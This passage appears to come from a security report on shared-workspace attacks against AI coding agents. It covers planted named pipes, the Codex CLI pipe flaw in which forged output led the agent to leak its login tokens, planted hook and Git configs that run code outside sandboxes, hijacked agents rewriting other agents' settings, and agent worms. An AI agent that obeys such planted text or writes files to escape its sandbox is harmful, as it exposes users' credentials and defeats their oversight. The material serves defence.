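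| Go's `os.Root` | Any path that leaves the directory at any step | Links that stay inside, mounted directories, device files, hard links |

`O_NOFOLLOW` is an option that a program sets when it opens a file. It applies only to the last name in the path, so it would miss the swapped `drafts` if the tool opened `drafts/plan.md` in one step. The walk above avoids this by opening each name separately.

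`openat2`, available since Linux 5.6, has the kernel follow the whole path in one system call. With `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, the kernel rejects all absolute links and any other step that leads out of the starting directory. According to the manual page *openat2(2)*, the call returns an error if a race prevents the kernel from ruling out an escape through `..`, and the program may then try again. The stricter `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` refuses every symbolic link, although the manual warns that using it everywhere can break working systems. `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` keeps the path from crossing into a mounted directory. The usual C library on Linux has no function for `openat2`, so programmers have to make the system call directly.

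Go has included `os.Root` since version 1.24. On Unix, it holds the workspace directory open and looks up names relative to it, using the `openat` family of system calls. Neil explains that it defends against objects an ordinary user can create, such as links, but not against those that only an administrator can create, such as one directory mounted inside another. According to Go's source code (2024), `os.Root` also does not block device files.

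Even this purpose-built tool had three escapes in 2026. In February, Mui (2026) submitted a fix for directory listings, which looked up each file's details by name a second time and could reach outside the workspace if a swap happened in between. In April, OSV's *GO-2026-4864* (2026) described a race on Linux in the function that changes a file's permissions. In July, OSV's *GO-2026-4970* (2026) described an escape that needed no race, in which a path ending in a slash, such as `symlink/`, could open a directory outside the workspace. The code relied on `O_NOFOLLOW` to refuse the link, but Go's developers found that the trailing slash makes the kernel follow it.

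Hard links get past all three options, because a hard link is a real file inside the workspace. To catch one, the tool has to check the open file's link count itself, and that check has the weaknesses described above. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` and `os.Root` also don't stop a link from redirecting a write to another file in the same workspace. If `notes.md` is a link to `AGENTS.md` in the same directory, a write to `notes.md` changes the next agent's instructions without leaving the workspace.

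Some harnesses, such as the MCP Filesystem server and OpenClaw, cannot easily use the full repair because they run on Node.js, whose file functions do not include the `openat` family, as Neil notes. OpenClaw's library works around this with an optional Python helper process that performs deletions, renames and some writes relative to an open directory. The helper is off by default because most installations do not need it, according to OpenClaw's *Secure file operations*. OpenClaw normally assumes that trusted code is handling untrusted paths for one trusted operator.

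The helper is for machines where untrusted processes, including those under the same UID, can change the same directories. A workspace shared with an agent that an attacker may hijack fits that description. OpenClaw advises operators who depend on the helper to choose the setting `require`, because with `auto` the program silently continues without the helper if the helper fails to start.

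## What can a planted named pipe do?

A planted named pipe can stall an agent, capture text the agent tries to save, or give the agent different text each time it reads the pipe. Checks for links don't catch it because the pipe is inside the workspace, has only one name and doesn't lead to another path.

### How a pipe behaves

A named pipe's directory entry only lets processes find each other. Suppose `/work/team/notes.md` is a pipe and an agent's file tool reads it.

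1. The tool opens `notes.md` and waits until another process opens the pipe for writing. A writer waits for a reader in the same way.
2. The other process writes, and the kernel passes the bytes to the tool through memory. If the pipe is empty, the reader waits. If it is full, the writer waits. The default capacity on Linux is usually 65,536 bytes, according to Linux man-pages' *pipe(7)*, or roughly 10,000 words of English.
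3. Reading removes the bytes from the pipe. The tool cannot go back to an earlier point, and a second reader gets only what the first has not taken.
4. When the last writer closes its end, the tool sees an end-of-file, just as it would with an ordinary file.

A named pipe's size in the directory listing stays at zero. Any process with the right permissions can open either end of the pipe, so all agents that share an account can open either end.

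A planted pipe can stall an agent by itself, but capturing or supplying text requires a running process at the other end. A pipe in a downloaded archive can therefore only stall an agent, while a hijacked agent with a shell can carry out all three attacks. The process at the other end must run on the same kernel as the victim. Containers that mount the same volume usually share a kernel, but two computers that mount the same network folder do not.

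No one appears to have published an attack on AI agents that uses Unix named pipes. The case for taking such attacks seriously rests on how pipes work and on flaws in older software. Some of those flaws led Linux's developers to limit when a program can open another user's pipe in certain directories.

### Stalling an agent

An agent told to summarise every file in a directory will eventually open a pipe planted there. The model cannot detect that its file tool is stuck, because the model generates no output until the harness returns a result.

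A time limit on opening the file is not enough, because the planter can open the other end and send nothing. The tool then opens the file successfully and waits for data. A tool that opens a file for reading and writing at once has a similar problem. According to the Linux man-pages, opening a pipe this way always succeeds on Linux. The tool then waits for data, and it never sees an end-of-file because it holds the writing end open itself.

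Users of the password manager 1Password have run into such hangs without an attacker. Developers often keep a project's passwords and keys in a file named `.env`. 1Password has a beta feature that replaces this file with a named pipe and supplies the contents whenever a program reads it. In May 2026, a user reported in *Strange Issue with environments (failure)* (rajeev, 2026) that one such pipe had stopped responding. Every program that tried to read it hung, including Docker containers that needed the file to start. Deleting and recreating the pipes solved the problem.

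The closest report involving an AI agent is timchambers's *1Password Environments issue with VSCode and Claude Code Extension*. Claude Code's extension for Visual Studio Code slowed down or stalled after timchambers turned on the 1Password feature. Another user had similar trouble and could recover only by quitting the editor. However, Claude Code worked normally in a terminal, and the editor's own display of Git changes got stuck even without Claude Code. The pipe may have been the cause, but the reports do not establish which program was waiting for it.

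Pipes can also disrupt programs that watch a directory for changes. 1Password warns that opening or reading its pipe can look like an edit to `.env`, which can make the web development tool Vite restart endlessly. A planted pipe might do the same to a test runner that restarts whenever an agent changes a file.

### Capturing what an agent saves

Suppose the lead agent has told the writer to save its work as `/work/team/report.md`, and a hijacked researcher knows this.

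1. The researcher creates a named pipe called `report.md` and starts a program that waits to read from it.
2. The writer's model asks its harness to save a report of 6,000 bytes. The harness checks the path and finds that it is inside the workspace, contains no links and has a link count of one.
3. The harness opens `report.md` for writing. The researcher's program is already at the other end, so the open succeeds immediately.
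4. The harness writes the text, and the kernel reports that it accepted all 6,000 bytes. The harness tells the model that it has saved the file.
5. The researcher's program receives the whole report. `report.md` still has a size of zero, and there is no copy on disk.

The lead agent now opens `report.md`, expecting the writer's work. The researcher's program can send an altered version through the pipe. It could also have already replaced the pipe with an ordinary file containing the altered report, so a later inspection of the directory would find no pipe. If the program does neither, the lead agent waits. The writer cannot reliably detect the attack by rereading its work, because the program can send the original text to the writer and the altered text to the lead agent.

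The report can disappear even if the researcher's program never reads a byte. The report's 6,000 bytes fit in the pipe's buffer, so the harness finishes writing and reports success. Once both processes have closed the pipe, the kernel discards any unread data.

In many shared workspaces, the researcher could have read and replaced the finished report without a pipe. The pipe is more useful when the writer runs under a different account and tries to keep its files private. A program can request private permissions for a file it creates, but the request has no effect if a file with that name already exists, so the pipe keeps the permissions that the planter gave it.

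The researcher's program receives nothing through the pipe if the harness saves its work by writing a temporary file and moving it over the agreed name, because the move replaces the pipe with an ordinary file.

### Changing the text between reads

A pipe also lets the planter send one text to the agent that checks a file and a different text to the agent that uses it. Suppose `tasks.md` is a pipe. A reviewing agent opens it, receives a harmless task list and approves it. A worker agent then opens `tasks.md` and receives different instructions. The pipe's name, owner, inode and reported size do not change between the two reads.

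With an ordinary file, the planter would have to change the contents between the reviewer's read and the worker's. A named pipe makes the timing much easier, because a process that opens it for writing waits until a reader opens it too. The planter's program can send the reviewer one text, close the pipe, then reopen it and wait to send the worker another.

The planter still has to guess which agent is reading, because the pipe does not identify the reader. Simultaneous reads are also hard to control. 1Password warns that when several programs read its `.env` pipe at once, the first succeeds and the others may fail. However, ordinary software will accept text from a pipe in place of a file. For example, standard libraries for loading `.env` files in Go, Java, Python and several other languages work with 1Password's pipe.

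A harness can prevent the substitution by reading the text once, saving it where other agents cannot change it, and using that copy for both the review and the work. Checking a hash of the contents on the first read does not help if the worker then opens the pipe again.

### Pipes that look like empty files

Some programs look up a file's size before they read it and stop if the size is zero. Esfahbod (2011) reported this mistake in GLib, a library that many Linux programs use, in *GMappedFile should fail on non-regular files*. One GLib function returned an empty file for anything that reported a size of zero. The developers changed it to do this only for regular files and to return an error otherwise. Their notes discuss device files rather than pipes, but a pipe also reports a size of zero.

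A more recent example, from March 2026, involves Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. *Bun cannot read 1Password-mounted .env files directly* (cellulosa, 2026) reports that Bun loaded no settings from a 1Password pipe, although the command `cat` displayed them correctly. Copying the contents into an ordinary file solved the problem. The user who reported the problem suspected that Bun could not handle pipes reliably, but nobody in the discussion confirmed the cause.

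In a shared workspace, a planted named pipe could hide text from a security check. If a scanner treats the pipe as empty but an agent's file tool reads it normally, the scanner will approve instructions it has not examined.

### Opening without waiting

The file-opening method in the previous section checks a file's type only after opening it. If the name belongs to a pipe, the tool may wait forever for the open to finish and never reach the check. Checking the type by name beforehand would bring back the check-to-use race.

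The solution is to open the file without waiting and then check the type of whatever the tool has opened:

```
file = open_inside(dir, last name), refusing links, without waiting
if the open failed: refuse
if file is not a regular file: close it and refuse
turn normal waiting back on
read or write file
```

On Unix, the option for this is `O_NONBLOCK`. Its effect depends on whether the tool is reading or writing.

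| How the tool opens the pipe | Nobody at the other end | Planter at the other end |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, normal open | Waits | Opens |
| Writing, normal open | Waits | Opens |
| Reading, `O_NONBLOCK` | Opens | Opens |
| Writing, `O_NONBLOCK` | Fails with an error | Opens |

Wherever the table says "Opens", the tool must still check the file's type before it reads or writes. With `O_NONBLOCK` alone, a read from a pipe that has no writer returns nothing, so the tool would treat the pipe as an empty file. If the planter has the other end open, the tool would send or receive text as before.

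SEI's *Do not perform operations on devices that are only appropriate for files*, a rule for C programmers, adds another check. The program records the file's type and inode before opening it, then refuses the file if either has changed. This mainly protects against device files, some of which have an effect as soon as a program opens them. SEI acknowledges that a race remains, and recommends keeping the files a program opens in a directory that untrusted users cannot change. A shared workspace rarely meets that condition. For pipes, the remaining race does little harm because opening one transfers no text, although it may alert whoever planted the pipe that a reader has arrived.

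Linux now has a simpler option, the `OPENAT2_REGULAR` flag, which makes `openat2` refuse anything except a regular file. Brauner (2026) describes it in *vfs openat2*, a request to merge new code into Linux 7.2. One of its stated purposes is to protect services from being redirected to pipes. Chowdhury explains in *openat2: new OPENAT2_REGULAR flag support* that if the program also asks to create the file, the kernel creates a regular file or opens an existing one. The patch notes on the news site LWN report successful tests on three file systems, in which attempts to open pipes returned an error.

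Linux 7.2 came out on 16 August 2026, according to Linux Journal's *Linux Kernel 7.2 Officially Released with Cache-Aware Scheduling* (2026). Harnesses get this protection only if their developers request the flag, and they still need the `O_NONBLOCK` method for older kernels.

Neither method protects commands that an agent runs through its shell. If `report.md` is a planted pipe and the agent runs `cat report.md`, `cat` opens the pipe without any of the file tool's checks. A time limit on shell commands ends a stall, but it does not prevent capture or substitution.

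Refusing every pipe would also block some legitimate uses. In *What If LLM Agents Coordinated Through the Filesystem Instead of HTTP?*, Biradar proposes named pipes for passing work directly from one agent to the next, but prefers to start with ordinary files because blocked pipes are hard to debug. A team that wants pipes can handle them with a separate tool, so the tool for ordinary files can still refuse them.

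### Windows pipes and the Codex CLI flaw

Windows keeps named pipes in a namespace shared by the whole machine, under `\\.\pipe\`, rather than in the workspace with other files. Any local user can list their names. Each pipe's access list specifies which accounts may connect, so restricting an agent to one directory does not determine which pipes it can reach. The Unix method for checking a file's type also does not transfer safely to Windows. SEI warns that the Windows function `GetFileType` can itself hang if the pipe is waiting for a read to finish.

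Cymulate's *OpenAI Codex CLI Named Pipe Vulnerability* describes how a mistake in these access lists let one user take over another user's coding agent. Codex created the pipes itself, and the attacker connected to them before the intended program could, so the attacker did not have to plant a pipe.

Whenever Codex ran a command in its Windows sandbox, its main process created three pipes, for the command's input, output and error messages. It then started a helper program, the runner, which was supposed to connect to the pipes, run the command and send back the output. But the pipes' access list gave full control to "Everyone", a Windows group that includes every account on the machine, so an ordinary user could watch for new Codex pipes and try to connect to them.

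Each pipe accepted only one connection, so if the attacker connected first, Windows rejected the real runner's connection because the pipe was busy. Codex did not check who was sending the output and treated it as the runner's. The attacker could then invent a result for the command, and Codex would pass it to the model and display it to the developer.

In Cymulate's demonstration, the false output was a message that the sandbox session had expired, with an instruction to run a command to renew it. The agent ran the command, which instead read the developer's OpenAI login file and sent its contents to another pipe that the attacker had created. The attacker did not interfere with the pipes for this second command, so the real runner could execute it.

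The sandbox should have stopped the command from sending data to the attacker. It restricted writing, but its list of permitted identities included Everyone. Because the attacker's pipe also accepted connections from Everyone, Windows allowed the write. The stolen file included a refresh token, which the attacker can use to get new login tokens after the original session ends. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt the developer's work could instead intercept every command and make Codex unusable.

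The attack required an account on the same Windows machine and a victim who ran at least one Codex command, but not administrator rights or a network connection. Cymulate gives the flaw a severity score of 8.5 out of 10, although the individual ratings it lists produce 8.2 under the standard formula. Both scores count as high. Cymulate sells security testing, but it says OpenAI confirmed the main attack.

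Cymulate reported the flaw on 18 February 2026, and OpenAI released the fix on 24 April. OpenAI added an access list that restricts the pipes to the sandbox's user account, and it made Codex verify that the connected program was the very runner process Codex had started. The process check matters more for agents that share a sandbox account, because the access list alone would still admit a hijacked agent running under that account.

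## How does a planted ordinary file take control of another agent?

A planted ordinary file takes control of another agent when the agent's model, its harness or one of its developer tools acts on the file's contents as instructions. Checks for links and pipes do not detect such a file.

### What obeys a handoff file

| What obeys the file | Examples | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| The model | `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md`, memory files, task lists | When the harness loads the text into the context |
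| The harness | Permission settings, hooks, lists of tool servers | At startup or at a set point in the session |
| Developer tools | `.git/config`, editor tasks, Python interpreters | When a program runs Git, opens the folder or looks for Python |

A model may refuse instructions written in a file, but a harness or developer tool carries out any valid setting. For example, a setting can define a hook, which is a command that the harness runs at a fixed moment, such as the end of an agent's turn. A setting can also list tool servers, which are programs that the harness starts so that the model can call them.

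Many of these kinds of files existed before AI agents. SafeDep's *Configuration Files That Run Code* lists tools whose configuration can contain a shell command, including the package managers npm, Composer and Bundler as well as editors and agents.

Harnesses usually ask the user to trust a folder before they act on its settings, but one approval can cover many settings. In a test by Check Point Research, a hook in a project's Claude Code settings ran as soon as the user accepted the opening prompt, which did not mention hooks. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026) describes similar tests by Adversa AI on Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Each agent started the tool servers listed in the project after a single prompt that defaulted to "yes". On an automated build server, Claude Code started them without any prompt.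 As with planted links, the user may have approved the folder before the file was planted.

Attackers already use these files. In June 2026, a worm called Miasma added a malicious program to five GitHub repositories, according to SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026). Configuration files in the repositories started the program through Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor, VS Code or the project's test command. Tenable describes malware that searches a computer for coding agents and adds a hook to each one, so that the malware runs again whenever the developer starts a session.

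### One agent rewrites another's settings

A hijacked agent can plant these files too. In September 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this with two agents that a developer used on the same code. In Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, poisoned text hijacks GitHub Copilot, which then adds a malicious tool server to Claude Code's configuration. The next time the developer uses Claude Code, it runs the attacker's program and could then rewrite Copilot's settings.

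After Rehberger's earlier reports, vendors had begun to stop agents from changing their own settings without permission, but Copilot could still write to Claude Code's settings. Microsoft decided that the demonstrated problem was not severe enough to fix immediately.

In *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* (March 2026), Kaplan found the same weakness in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each agent generally refused to weaken its own security settings but wrote settings that weakened the other's. Both tended to recognise the attack when one file contained the instructions for both agents, but neither objected when it saw only the part that concerned the other. Kaplan gives no success rate, so the experiment shows that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is.

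Codex's sandbox did not prevent the attack because it made only Codex's own configuration directory read-only. Codex could still write to the rest of the workspace, including Claude Code's settings, which it treated as ordinary project files. The new settings took effect only when Claude Code next started, and Codex might have finished its work by then.

Protecting only an agent's own settings therefore leaves the other product's settings exposed wherever two products share a directory. To prevent this with a list of forbidden files, each vendor would have to include every other vendor's configuration files and update the list as they change.

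Claude Code and Codex both let an administrator set limits, stored outside the workspace, that project files cannot override. For example, an administrator can prohibit the mode in which an agent acts without asking. Kaplan warns that administrators have to configure these limits separately for each agent and that neither product is locked down by default. Even with these limits, a model can still follow hostile text in `AGENTS.md` using whatever permissions it has left.

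### Written inside the sandbox, run outside it

In July 2026, Pillar Security published seven ways around the protections of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google Antigravity. In five of them, an agent wrote a file that a program outside the sandbox later acted on. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, argue that a sandbox has to account for what an agent can write and what other programs later do with it, as well as what the agent can run.

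| Product | Planted file | What acted on it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Hook settings in Claude Code's format | Cursor's hook engine | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Git settings in a directory not named `.git` | Cursor's Git extension | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Python interpreter | Cursor's Python extension | Fixed in 3.1.2 |
| Codex | `.git/config` | Git, when someone next compared files | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
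| Antigravity | `.vscode/tasks.json` | The editor's task runner | Google accepted the report but considered the attack difficult |

The hook flaw arose because Cursor also read hook settings written for Claude Code, as Cohen (2026) found in *The hook was already in the workspace*. A sandboxed agent could create a settings file, and when the agent's turn ended, Cursor ran the command in that file with the user's full rights and without asking. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-48124* lists both a malicious workspace and an "agent-created file" as possible sources of the hook. Any other agent that could write to the workspace could therefore have planted it.

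Cursor's sandbox protected Git settings by blocking writes to any path ending in `.git/config`. Like the path checks described earlier, this rule examined only the name. But Git lets a repository keep its settings in a directory with another name. Cohen (2026), in *Git directories do not have to be called .git*, put a command in settings stored this way, which the rule did not block. Cursor's Git extension then detected the new repository and ran Git on it outside the sandbox, and Git ran the command.

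A virtual environment is a folder that holds a project's own Python interpreter, the program that runs Python code. Cursor's Python extension looks for these folders and runs each interpreter to find out its version. Lisichkin (2026), in *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it*, replaced an interpreter with a program that did something else first. A similar rule that blocked the usual folder names would not have prevented this, because the extension recognises a virtual environment by the files inside it. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-73217*, Cursor fixed the flaw in version 3.1.2.

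In *GitPwned*, Fogel (2026) reached `.git/config` through a Git command that Codex ran outside its sandbox and without an approval prompt, because the command normally only displays information.

Antigravity's list of forbidden files included several in the editor's configuration folder, `.vscode`, but omitted `tasks.json`, which can make the editor run a command when someone opens the project. In *A time bomb in .vscode* (Lisichkin, 2026), the agent writes this file and asks the user to restart the editor, which then runs the command outside the sandbox.

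Adding `tasks.json` to the list would fix this case but would not protect other files missing from the list. Lisichkin thinks a list of permitted files would be safer, but that it would interrupt normal work and still control only what the agent writes. Lisichkin wants the editor to stop automatically running configuration that an agent has written.

Cohen prefers to secure hooks by running them under the same sandbox and approval rules as the agent's own commands. An agent then gains no advantage by planting a hook for itself. This helps less when one agent plants a hook for another, because the hook would run in the second agent's sandbox, which may be looser than the first's.

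Pillar sells software that monitors these handoffs, so it has an interest in presenting them as a neglected danger. Still, Cursor and OpenAI fixed the flaws Pillar reported to them.

### GitSpawn

On 1 September 2026, Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security published GitSpawn, a set of eight flaws in seven command-line agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. All eight involved the Git setting `core.fsmonitor`, whose value is a command that Git runs to find out which files have changed. Git reads this setting from the repository's own `.git/config`.

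Heaton (2026), in *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it*, explains that coding agents run commands such as `git status` at startup to learn the state of the project. A Git setting planted in the repository can contain a command, which Git then runs with the user's rights and outside the agent's sandbox. This happened before the user had accepted the trust prompt in Claude Code and Hermes Agent, and before the user had logged in to Qwen Code.

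Cloning a repository does not copy its `.git/config`, so an outsider has to send the whole folder, for example as a zip file or through a shared drive. A hijacked agent in the workspace can instead write the setting into a repository that the user cloned normally, as GitLab's *DeepSeek-Reasonix* (2026) points out. Separate worktrees may not contain the damage, because a repository's worktrees normally share one Git configuration.

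Manifold had already found a flaw in Cursor's worktree feature. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*, a cloned repository could run a command before the trust prompt and outside the sandbox. Cursor shipped a fix three days after receiving the report, which it classified as having no security impact, and published no advisory.

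The underlying problem was well known. According to *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026), VS Code's developers dealt with it in 2021. The software company Sonar found it in Claude Code in April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it, but it returned in June. A second route was still open on 1 September. Vendors told Manifold that five of its eight reports duplicated earlier ones.

The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) counted four unpatched flaws at publication. That count is out of date because OSV's *CVE-2026-71963* records a fix for Hermes Agent.

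A harness can block this attack by blanking `core.fsmonitor` every time it runs Git. In Grith's test of one hostile setting on Git 2.43.0, blanking stopped the attack, but a safeguard that Git introduced in 2022 did not.

However, `core.fsmonitor` is one of several Git settings that can run a command. DeepSeek-Reasonix Studio, a desktop Git program for people who work with coding agents, had disabled four such features. GitLab found that the program had not disabled clean filters, which are commands that transform a file before Git compares it with another version. A repository can define any number of these filters under any names, so a fixed list of settings cannot cover them.

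A comment in the program's code mentioned the gap, and its developers closed it on 30 September. GitLab advises tool makers to override every relevant setting, including each filter the repository defines, or to avoid Git's filters by comparing the raw file contents themselves.

### Agent worms

An agent that obeys a planted file can then plant one for the next agent. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) tested this on three open-source agent frameworks. They do not name the frameworks because the maintainers are still dealing with the flaws.

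The central concept is the persistent carrier, a file or other stored state whose contents last from one turn or session to the next and later reach a model or another interpreter with authority to act. For example, a memory file is a carrier if the framework loads it into the model's context, but a log that no agent or tool ever opens is not.

Zha and Wang wrote a program that searches a framework's source code for places where stored text enters the model's context. It found 31 carriers in the three frameworks. Twenty-six entered through the user prompt, which normally holds the current request, and five through the system prompt, which holds standing instructions. Models complied more often with attacks in the user prompt, but the paper describes the rates only as "high" and "lower".

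The worm spreads in a cycle:

1. An agent reads the attacker's message in a chat channel.
2. The agent saves the message, or its own version of it, in a carrier.
3. The framework later loads the carrier, for example during a scheduled check for new tasks.
4. The agent follows the loaded text and posts a message to the channel.
5. Another agent reads the message and repeats the cycle.

In all three frameworks, one message started a chain that infected three agents without any human action. A separate three-agent chain crossed from one framework to another. In a further test, an infected agent that could only handle files and messages got an agent that could run commands to carry out the attacker's instructions.

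Both models in the study, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, complied every time, but the paper does not give the number of trials. Both are also well behind current models, so these rates may not hold for newer ones.

The worm spread between agents through chat, not a common directory. In a shared workspace, an infected agent could write directly to a carrier that another agent loads, without using chat.

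Zha and Wang describe the dangerous sequence as follows:

$$W^{\tau}(f) \prec R^{\uparrow}(f) \prec A^{H}$$

Here, $W^{\tau}(f)$ is a write that puts attacker-influenced text into carrier $f$. $R^{\uparrow}(f)$ is an exposed read, which passes that text to a model or another interpreter with authority. $A^{H}$ is a high-risk action, such as running a command or messaging another agent, and $\prec$ means "happens before". The three events may be days apart and involve different agents.

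Their defence, RTW-A, breaks the sequence at a different point for each kind of content:

- **Standing instructions and settings:** agents cannot change them while running.
- **Ordinary workspace files:** the framework labels a file as tainted if an attacker may have influenced it. It will not load a tainted file into a model that can still take high-risk actions. A separate program may check the file and return a limited result, such as an error code.
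- **Memory:** new notes go into a holding area. Only entries that fit a fixed format and have limited authority and lifetime become trusted memory.
- **Web pages, emails and other outside content:** the model may read them, but high-risk actions are then blocked or need approval. This lasts until the framework resets the context or a check outside the model clears the content.

Zha and Wang tested RTW-A on one framework, where it blocked all the demonstrated attacks. They also prove that no attacker-controlled text can complete the sequence under the defence, because the framework refuses the read if the text comes from a tainted file and blocks the high-risk action if the text comes directly from outside.

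The proof applies only if the framework controls every exposed read and every high-risk action, and labels stay with the content. A shell makes these conditions hard to guarantee. If an agent copies a tainted file with a shell command, a framework that monitors only its own file tools may not label the copy. Zha and Wang acknowledge that agents with direct access to the file system would need extra enforcement from the operating system or a container.

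The defence could also interfere with ordinary teamwork. A researcher that reads the web produces tainted notes, so the writer could read them only after giving up high-risk actions, including messaging other agents and changing shared state. Zha and Wang report that legitimate work continued in their tests, but they do not measure how often the defence blocked or delayed it.

### Who may write and who wrote

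File permissions alone cannot solve this problem, because whoever plants the file often needs write access for legitimate work, and the harm comes from how another agent or program uses the file. The same sentence may be harmless in a draft that a person will edit and dangerous in `AGENTS.md`. Permissions also cannot distinguish a change the user wanted from one an attacker induced.

Zha and Wang tested this with one framework's permission system. Without permission to send messages, an infected agent stayed infected but did not spread the worm. Without permission to write files, it spread the worm but did not stay infected. Removing both permissions stopped the worm but also prevented the agent from doing its normal work. In a shared workspace, blocking messages might not stop the spread, because agents can pass text to one another through files.

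Permissions work for files that no agent needs to change, such as settings that an administrator can make read-only. They are less useful for plans, task lists and memory files, which agents have to update. The reader of such a file needs a way to tell who wrote the current contents.

The owner recorded by the file system is weak evidence of who wrote a file, because agents may share an account and a file keeps its owner when another permitted account edits it. A digital signature, which is a code computed from the file's contents with a secret key, is stronger evidence because it no longer matches if anyone changes the file. The key has to be out of the agents' reach, such as in a harness outside the sandbox, or a hijacked agent could sign files in another agent's name.

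A file can carry a valid signature even if an attacker influenced its author. If a web page hijacks the researcher, for example, the harness may correctly sign the researcher's hostile notes. The writer's harness therefore also needs a rule about what each author may decide. It could accept facts for a report from the researcher, but not new permissions or commands.

Cohen and colleagues want products to record whether a user, a repository or an agent created each file. Zha and Wang's labels record whether untrusted content may have influenced the text. These labels would flag the hijacked researcher's notes despite the valid signature, but they would also flag honest notes based on the same kinds of web pages.

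## Which operating system rules block planted objects?

Ordinary Unix permissions can stop one user from changing another's files, and the sticky bit can stop that user from deleting or renaming them. Neither stops an attacker from planting something under a name that nobody has used yet. For that case, Linux has four more settings that make the kernel refuse certain links, pipes and files belonging to someone else. All of these rules compare user IDs, so they help only if the agents run under different accounts.

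### Permissions and the sticky bit

Suppose agents A, B and C have UIDs 1001, 1002 and 1003, and all three can write to `/work/team`. B saves `findings.md` there and makes it read-only for everyone else. If `/work/team` is an ordinary directory, C can still delete the file and put a link in its place.

Making the directory sticky prevents this. According to the Linux kernel source code, a process can then remove a file's name only if it owns the file, owns the directory, or has `CAP_FOWNER`, a privilege that root (the administrator account) normally holds. The same test applies when a process renames a file or moves a new file over an old one. C meets none of these conditions, so it cannot remove, rename or replace B's `findings.md`.

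Creating a name is much easier, because the kernel checks only that the name is free and that the process may write to the directory and look up names in it. If B always saves its report as `report.md`, A can create a link, pipe or file with that name before B's first save.

The sticky bit then prevents B from deleting A's planted object or moving a finished report over it. Writing the report to a temporary file and moving it into place therefore fails in a sticky directory, although it gets around a planted pipe in an ordinary one.

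The sticky bit also covers only the directory that carries it. If A creates a subdirectory, A owns it and chooses its permissions.

### The four settings

An administrator changes each setting by writing a number to a file in `/proc/sys/fs/`. The setting applies to the whole kernel, so all containers on a machine share it. Zero turns a rule off. The Linux kernel's *Documentation for /proc/sys/fs/* summarises the other values, and the source code gives the exact conditions. macOS has the sticky bit but not these four settings.

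`protected_symlinks` can be 0 or 1. At 1, the kernel refuses to follow a symbolic link if all of these are true:

- The link is the last name in the path.
- The link's directory is sticky and world-writable, which means that every user may write to it.
- The process following the link has a different UID from the link's owner.
- The directory and the link have different owners.

`protected_hardlinks` can also be 0 or 1, but it controls who may create a hard link, because a finished one looks like any other name. At 1, a user without `CAP_FOWNER` who does not own a file can give it a second name only if all of these are true:

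- It is a regular file.
- The user may both read and write it.
- It is not a program that runs with its owner's or group's rights instead of the user's.

This rule applies in every directory, sticky or not. It stops A from making a hard link to B's private files. A can still link to a file of B's that A is allowed to read and write, but A could change that file directly.

Ubuntu's *File handling* explains why hard links need to be restricted. Without the restriction, if system files and home directories are on the same partition, a user could create a hard link in their home directory to the file of password hashes. A privileged program that avoids symbolic links might still open that file by mistake through the hard link. Users could also keep a vulnerable program available after an upgrade by making a hard link to it beforehand.

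The two link rules support each other. Without the hard link rule, A could give a second name to a symbolic link that B owns. The symbolic link rule would let B follow it because B's UID matches the link's owner. Turning on the hard link rule does not affect hard links that already exist.

`protected_fifos` and `protected_regular` can be 0, 1 or 2. They apply when a program opens a name with `O_CREAT`, an option that asks the kernel to create the file if it does not exist. Functions for saving a file normally use this option. At 1, the kernel refuses the open if all of these are true:

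- The name already belongs to a pipe (for `protected_fifos`) or a regular file (for `protected_regular`).
- The directory is sticky and world-writable.
- The process opening the object does not own it.
- The directory and the object have different owners.

At 2, the rule also covers sticky directories that only the owner and a group can write to.

A can set a trap with an empty regular file by creating `report.md` and letting everyone write to it. If B saves a report there, the file keeps the permissions A gave it, as a planted pipe would, so A can read or alter what B wrote. With `protected_regular` on, B's save fails before any text reaches the file.

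In February 2018, the kernel developer Kees Cook tested the pipe and file rules in a patch by Mesoraca (2018). Cook put a pipe and a regular file in `/tmp`, changed their owner to another user and let everyone write to them. With both rules set to 0, an ordinary user could open each with `O_CREAT` and write five bytes to it. With both set to 1, the same attempts to open them failed with "Permission denied".

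If auditing is on, the kernel also records refusals by all four rules in its audit log. The entries in Cook's test include the program, its UID, the path and the object's owner. These details help an administrator tell a planted object from an ordinary permissions mistake, which produces the same error message.

### Worked example: one attacker, four directories

In each directory below, agent A has planted a symbolic link, a pipe and a regular file under names that agent B will use. Everyone may read and write the pipe and the file. B opens the link and uses `O_CREAT` when saving to the pipe and the file. In the last column, agent C tries to delete a file that B saved earlier. Both link settings are set to 1, and all three agents belong to the group in the last row.

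| Directory | A's link | A's pipe | A's regular file | C deletes B's file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticky, world-writable, owner root | Refused: neither B nor root owns the link | Refused at 1 or 2: neither B nor root owns the pipe | Refused at 1 or 2: neither B nor root owns the file | Refused: C owns neither the file nor the directory |
| Sticky, world-writable, owner A | Followed: A owns both link and directory | Opened: A owns both pipe and directory | Opened: A owns both file and directory | Refused: C owns neither the file nor the directory |
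| Not sticky, world-writable, owner root | Followed: the directory is not sticky | Opened: the directory is not sticky | Opened: the directory is not sticky | Allowed: C may write to the directory |
| Sticky, group-writable only, owner root | Followed: the directory is not world-writable | Opened at 1, refused at 2: only 2 covers group-writable directories | Opened at 1, refused at 2: only 2 covers group-writable directories | Refused: C owns neither the file nor the directory |

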